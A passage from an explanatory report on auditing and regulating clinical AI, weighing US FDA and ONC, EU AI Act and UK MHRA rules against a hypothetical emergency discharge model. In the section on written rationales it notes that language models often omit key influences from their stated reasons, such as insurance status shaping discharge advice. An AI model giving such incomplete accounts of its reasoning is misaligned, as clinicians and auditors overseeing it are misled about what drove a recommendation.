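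VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each 1,024-token passage rather than to each person, which would suit medical records poorly. Half the patients in Stibbe and colleagues' training data had records of 337 tokens or fewer, but the longest record had 221,352, enough to fill more than 200 such passages. The people with the longest records, who are often the sickest, would get the weakest protection. A hospital should therefore ask whether a supplier's guarantee covers a patient's whole record.

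The loss of accuracy is also uneven. In *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2021), Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues trained private models to predict deaths in hospital and to classify chest X-rays. They found that accuracy fell steeply as privacy protection increased, and that large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on the predictions. This is awkward for a project like Foresight, whose developers argued that they needed the whole population's data to represent minority groups and people with rare diseases. Those patients are most at risk from memorisation, and private training may also reduce accuracy most for them.

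### Letting auditors in

Tonekaboni and colleagues chose EHRMamba2 partly because researchers can obtain its training data. They point out that other models were trained on datasets that outsiders cannot access. The original *Foresight*'s developers published their code but withheld the training data to protect patients' privacy. As a result, outsiders know less about models trained on restricted data and have more difficulty testing them.

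These audits would require more than prompting the model. To compare training patients with others, an auditor needs both groups' records and a list showing who belongs to which group. That list is itself sensitive if the data come from a specialist clinic.

One answer is to bring auditors into the secure environment. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) describes a Dutch research competition that did something similar with population registers, which are government data on everyone in the country. Selected outside teams worked on a shared system with no internet access. They could not export data about individuals and needed approval to export code or results. One team later used about 4,000 hours on the environment's graphics computers to train a model from scratch, so supervised access can support demanding work.

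Auditors could examine Foresight in this way without removing the model or any record from the secure environment. They could also train a second version with canaries, which would be practical if training again took four days on eight processors. medConfidential, which has criticized the project, argues that researchers should do this kind of testing there and release only what they learn. The pause has stopped the researchers' access, so an audit would also need new permission.

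The checks on results could stop an audit from reporting its most important finding. Secure environments often suppress very small counts, because a table entry of one can point to a person. NHS staff would have little reason to block a pair of averages like 16.4% and 16.8%, but this rule could block a finding that the model had memorised a single patient's record. The auditor would need a way to report "at least one patient" to someone with the power to withdraw the model, without publishing anything that identified the patient.

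Better tools may help staff decide what can safely leave a secure environment. In March 2025, DARE UK, a programme for secure research on sensitive data, launched the VISTA project to try out AI and new methods of checking results in the East of England's secure environment. But NHS England decides who can enter its own environment, and it was a partner in building and promoting Foresight. An auditor whom NHS England chose, admitted and supervised would have good access to the evidence but would not be fully independent.

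## What do regulators ask for?

A supplier can refuse an auditor's request for documents unless a contract or a law requires it to provide them. The law could require the supplier of the discharge model to provide information about the system, such as which patients' data it was trained on. It could require reasons for an individual output, such as the advice to send one woman home. Or it could require evidence of performance, such as how many discharged patients come back and need admission. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom combine these requirements differently, and all three are changing their rules.

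### The American exemption

In the United States, a lot depends on whether the discharge model is a medical device. If it is, the FDA oversees it, and the supplier will often need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the definition of a device through the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency reads the four conditions. Software has to meet all of them:

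1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its developer intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

A supplier that meets these conditions does not have to show the FDA that its recommendations are good. Congress in effect accepted reasons that clinicians can review in place of official evidence of performance. This makes sense if clinicians who can check advice usually catch bad advice, but the experiments with heat maps and written explanations give that assumption little support.

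The discharge model meets the first condition as long as it reads a radiologist's written report. If it analysed the ultrasound images itself, it would be a device. Insurance could be a problem under the second condition, because the FDA wants accepted sources to support a fact's relevance to patient care, and a supplier might struggle to find one for the idea that uninsured patients need less time in hospital.

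The FDA reads the third condition as excluding software that issues a specific directive instead of offering options. It does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A few hours' observation would also be reasonable for the woman with abdominal pain, so a bare recommendation to discharge her might not qualify for this exception. The supplier could switch to a ranked list of options, which the FDA accepts. But a list may not be safer. Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment accepted far more wrong advice from a ranked list than from a single diagnosis.

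Some of the FDA's own examples come close to the discharge case. Those on the left still have to meet the remaining conditions.

| Exempt, or left alone by the FDA | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Recommends one care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain from trauma or another emergency |
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts that risk for the next 24 hours |
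| Helps a clinician assemble discharge papers | Advises whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist centre |

A model that recommends discharge from an emergency department looks more like the examples on the right. The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which gets worse under pressure.

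The FDA has not defined "time-critical", as the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The term could cover many healthcare settings, according to National Law Review. The woman is stable and could wait an hour, but a model for all adults with abdominal pain will also process the notes of people who need surgery immediately. A supplier seeking the exemption could limit the model to stable patients whose results are back, though the FDA might still disagree.

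### Could a written rationale count as the basis?

Even if the supplier imposes that limit, the FDA recommends much more than a short justification from the model for meeting the fourth condition, which is that the clinician can review the basis of the model's advice.

| What the FDA recommends | Could the model's written rationale provide it? |
|---|---|
| The purpose, intended users and intended patients | No, the supplier has to state these |
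| The inputs, their relevance and the quality required | Partly, though the text may leave out an input that mattered |
| How developers built and validated the software, on what data and with what results | No, this requires records of development and testing |
| Relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data | Partly, if it says, for example, that the white-cell count has not arrived |

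The word "basis" covers information about the system and evidence of its performance, as well as the reasons for a particular output. A rationale alone would not be enough, but a rationale with good documentation might be, depending on what the clinician has to be able to review.

If the clinician has to review the clinical grounds for discharge, a rationale could work well. The FDA gives the example of software that lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a guideline. Similarly, a language model could quote a guideline on abdominal pain and list the woman's findings beside it. The clinician could then check the quotation and the findings, even though the same model wrote the recommendation and the reasons.

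The rationale is much weaker if the clinician has to review what produced the recommendation. In another example, about follow-up after a mammogram, the FDA classes the software as a device partly because clinicians cannot see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". Language models often leave such influences out of their written reasons. If the patient's lack of insurance affected the advice but the text mentions only settled pain and normal tests, the clinician has not seen one of the key variables.

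The guidance doesn't settle how the exemption applies to generated text, and Covington lists AI among the subjects the FDA did not address. A supplier would be safest assuming that fluent text alone does not qualify a tool for the exemption. A tool that matches a patient to a cited guideline for a non-urgent decision has a much stronger case. Even then, the criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to do. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for its recommendations, so a tool could qualify without anyone measuring how often clinicians catch its mistakes.

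### If the model is a device

Once a tool counts as a device, American regulators focus on its performance. The standard has often been low in practice, since hardly any of the AI devices they had cleared by late 2025 had been evaluated for patient outcomes.

The FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026. The agency says it does not represent draft or final guidance. Binding or even formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

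Under the main proposals described in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the FDA would judge a tool's risk by how much it does on its own and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Developers would first run benchmarks, then confirm the results in conditions closer to care, for example by testing the tool on real past cases, running it without using its output in care, or doing a prospective study. The discharge model directs a decision that could end in a burst appendix, so it would presumably need stronger evidence than a tool that looks up drug names.

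The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz welcomes parts of the paper but notes that the agency has been reluctant to do this, although earlier guidance allowed it. She also points out that the FDA does not explain how developers should set acceptance criteria for a product whose outputs vary.

Independent organisations might run some of the tests and look after the test data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A developer then could not choose the test cases and would find it harder to train on them, which would help with two problems in current audits. The paper also suggests that companies such as OpenAI could voluntarily file information about their underlying models with the FDA, for device makers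 to cite. The device maker would still have to evaluate the finished product.

The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Vaidya reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) that hospital and doctor groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. The groups argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate the devices. This is true of the underlying model, but only the hospital can see how its staff use the devices' advice.

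### The American label that ends in December

Separate federal rules have required information about predictive tools whether or not they are medical devices. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health-record software, and hospitals rely on certified products to take part in Medicare's data-sharing programmes. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply with it. These attributes include who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performed in validation and how the developer will monitor it. Developers have also had to manage the tools' risks.

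ONC published the repeal of both requirements on 28 October 2026 in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule known as HTI-5. They remain in force until 28 December. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed 14. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the final rule as significantly scaled back, but ONC kept the repeal of the AI "model cards".

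Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the reasons for and against the repeal. ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most commenters on this part opposed it. Some replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

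The critics have the better argument about who uses this information. A busy clinician has no time to study 31 attributes, but an auditor needs most of them, and a purchasing committee could use them to reject a tool that nobody had tested on suitable patients. Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts, though large hospital groups will probably get it more easily than a small rural hospital that depends on one supplier.

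The old rule covered only tools that came as part of certified software (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026), so a discharge model that the hospital bought elsewhere might never have had a card. The discrimination rule cannot make up for the repeal, because it covers race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability, but not insurance status.

Nonalgorithmic contrasts the repeal with a Medicare pilot in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinical staff reviewed the requests. Staff therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. This is useful evidence of how much the human review matters, although it is not an error rate, because a system may be designed to pass doubtful cases to people. The public has these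 figures only because the government kept records and a campaign group sued to obtain them.

### The European Union

European law has no equivalent of the American exemption for reviewable advice. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an outside organisation called a notified body has to assess it. The manufacturer must have clinical evidence and keep collecting data after the product goes on sale. A supplier of the discharge model could not avoid these requirements by adding a good justification to each recommendation.

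The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI devices that a notified body must assess. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the deployer, here the hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

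Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* that the Act does not require heat maps, SHAP scores or any other particular method, though they think such methods may help a developer comply. A supplier might also comply largely through documentation that states what a recommendation means, how often it is wrong and when to ignore it. Article 13 therefore mainly requires information about the system. Article 14 adds human oversight, which includes making sure that the people overseeing the system can override it and know about automation bias.

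Article 86 gives patients the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the patient considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

This right covers only systems in the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Most medical AI is high-risk because it is a medical device, and that alone does not bring it under Article 86. However, Annex III also lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems. A supplier could argue that triage means sorting patients by urgency when they arrive, whereas the discharge model advises on what happens at the end of a visit. The woman could reply that both decide who gets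 urgent care. If she is correct, she has a claim under Article 86, unlike a patient whose tumour was missed by a scan-reading program.

Even a successful claim might not reveal what caused the recommendation. The hospital could justify the discharge by answering that a model advised it, that the clinician examined her and agreed, and that the main grounds were settled pain and normal tests. If nobody had tested the effect of the insurance line, the hospital could give this answer honestly and still leave out the most important influence.

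European data protection law also gives people rights over significant decisions that software makes alone. Those rights don't cover a discharge decision that a clinician really makes herself, but they may apply if she approves every recommendation without reading it. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it.

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first of them were due to start, according to National Law Review. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives the old and new dates:

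| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A European hospital that bought the discharge model today could rely on device law for evidence but would have to negotiate for most of what Article 13 will require. Article 86 is also unlikely to help the woman much before December 2027, because it depends on the high-risk classification.

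### The United Kingdom

The UK government asked a National Commission, led by NHS doctors, how to regulate AI in healthcare. The commission looked at accountability, transparency and clinical practice as well as device safety, and published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) on 10 September. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). Accepting them does not change the law, and a full timetable is due by spring 2027.

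The main change is from approving a device once to monitoring it for as long as hospitals use it. The commission recommended introducing new tools to patients in stages, monitoring them continuously, and giving the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) stronger enforcement powers, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). The government has said it will explore "staged authorisation", which would let the NHS use a promising tool early, under close supervision, while researchers collect more evidence.

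The discharge model might start in three hospitals, where a senior doctor would review every recommendation to send someone home. The MHRA could allow more hospitals to use it if missed admissions stayed below an agreed limit. This would produce evidence from real care but expose the first patients to more uncertainty, and rare harms could still go unnoticed. The scheme depends on setting the limit beforehand and being willing to withdraw the tool if missed admissions exceed it.

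The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices after approval. This may be the most important early step for generative models, because suppliers replace them so often. In 2027 the agency will consult on which AI tools count as devices and how to classify their risk, which was the commission's first recommendation.

Explanation has a smaller place in these plans. According to Digital Watch's *MHRA report highlights public priorities for AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), members of the public and other contributors to the commission's work wanted transparent decision-making, monitoring, clear accountability and human oversight. Transparent decision-making could mean giving reasons for each output, but it could also mean telling patients that a hospital uses AI, or publishing test results. None of the first steps the government announced would require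 suppliers to explain individual recommendations. British data protection law, like the EU's, gives people extra rights when no human is meaningfully involved in a decision, but those rights would not normally apply to a discharge that a clinician approves.

The MHRA also opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock in October. AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which the regulator and developers try out ways of regulating products before making them general rules. National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* describes its purpose as testing new approaches to regulating AI devices. The commission's recommendations helped determine the new phase's themes. A team working on the discharge model could use a programme like this to find out, for instance, which tests detect a harmful change of model soonest.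 Because the programme tests regulation, a hospital should not treat a product's participation as proof that the product is safe.

### Explanation, evidence and the tools outside both

The same discharge model would face different demands in each place in December 2026. The table assumes that a clinician makes the final decision.

| | Information about the system | Reasons for an individual output | Evidence of performance |
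|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31 attributes until 28 December, if the model came with certified record software | A condition of escaping device regulation | Required if the model is a device |
| European Union | Instructions under device law now; more under the AI Act from August 2028 | Possibly, if the model counts as emergency triage, once the delayed rules apply | Required now under device law |
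| United Kingdom | Instructions under device law | No specific duty | Required under device law; staged authorisation under discussion |

American law relies on explanation the most. If a tool gives reasons that can be reviewed, its developer may not have to show the FDA evidence. European and British regulators start with evidence. European lawmakers have added a right to reasons for some patients, while the British plans put more weight on what happens after a tool enters clinical use. None of the three legal systems clearly entitles a patient to learn what caused the model's output.

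Regulators may not require explanation or audit for many generative tools. They decide whether software is a medical device largely by the purpose its maker states, so a general-purpose chatbot sold for writing and research can fall outside device law even if a clinician pastes a patient's notes into it. In its discussion paper, the FDA leaves open which generative tools are devices and acknowledges that some or all of those now used in healthcare may lie outside the focus of its oversight.

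Software that only drafts or summarises is another likely gap. The FDA lists patient summaries and help with discharge papers among its examples of exempt functions, provided the software meets all four conditions. Yet a summary that omits the woman's steroids could lead a clinician to send her home just as easily as a bad recommendation could. The same assistant might produce both the summary and the discharge advice, with the FDA regulating only the advice. Negligence law could still apply if she were harmed, but before then the hospital would have to rely on its own tests and whatever its contract required the supplier to disclose.
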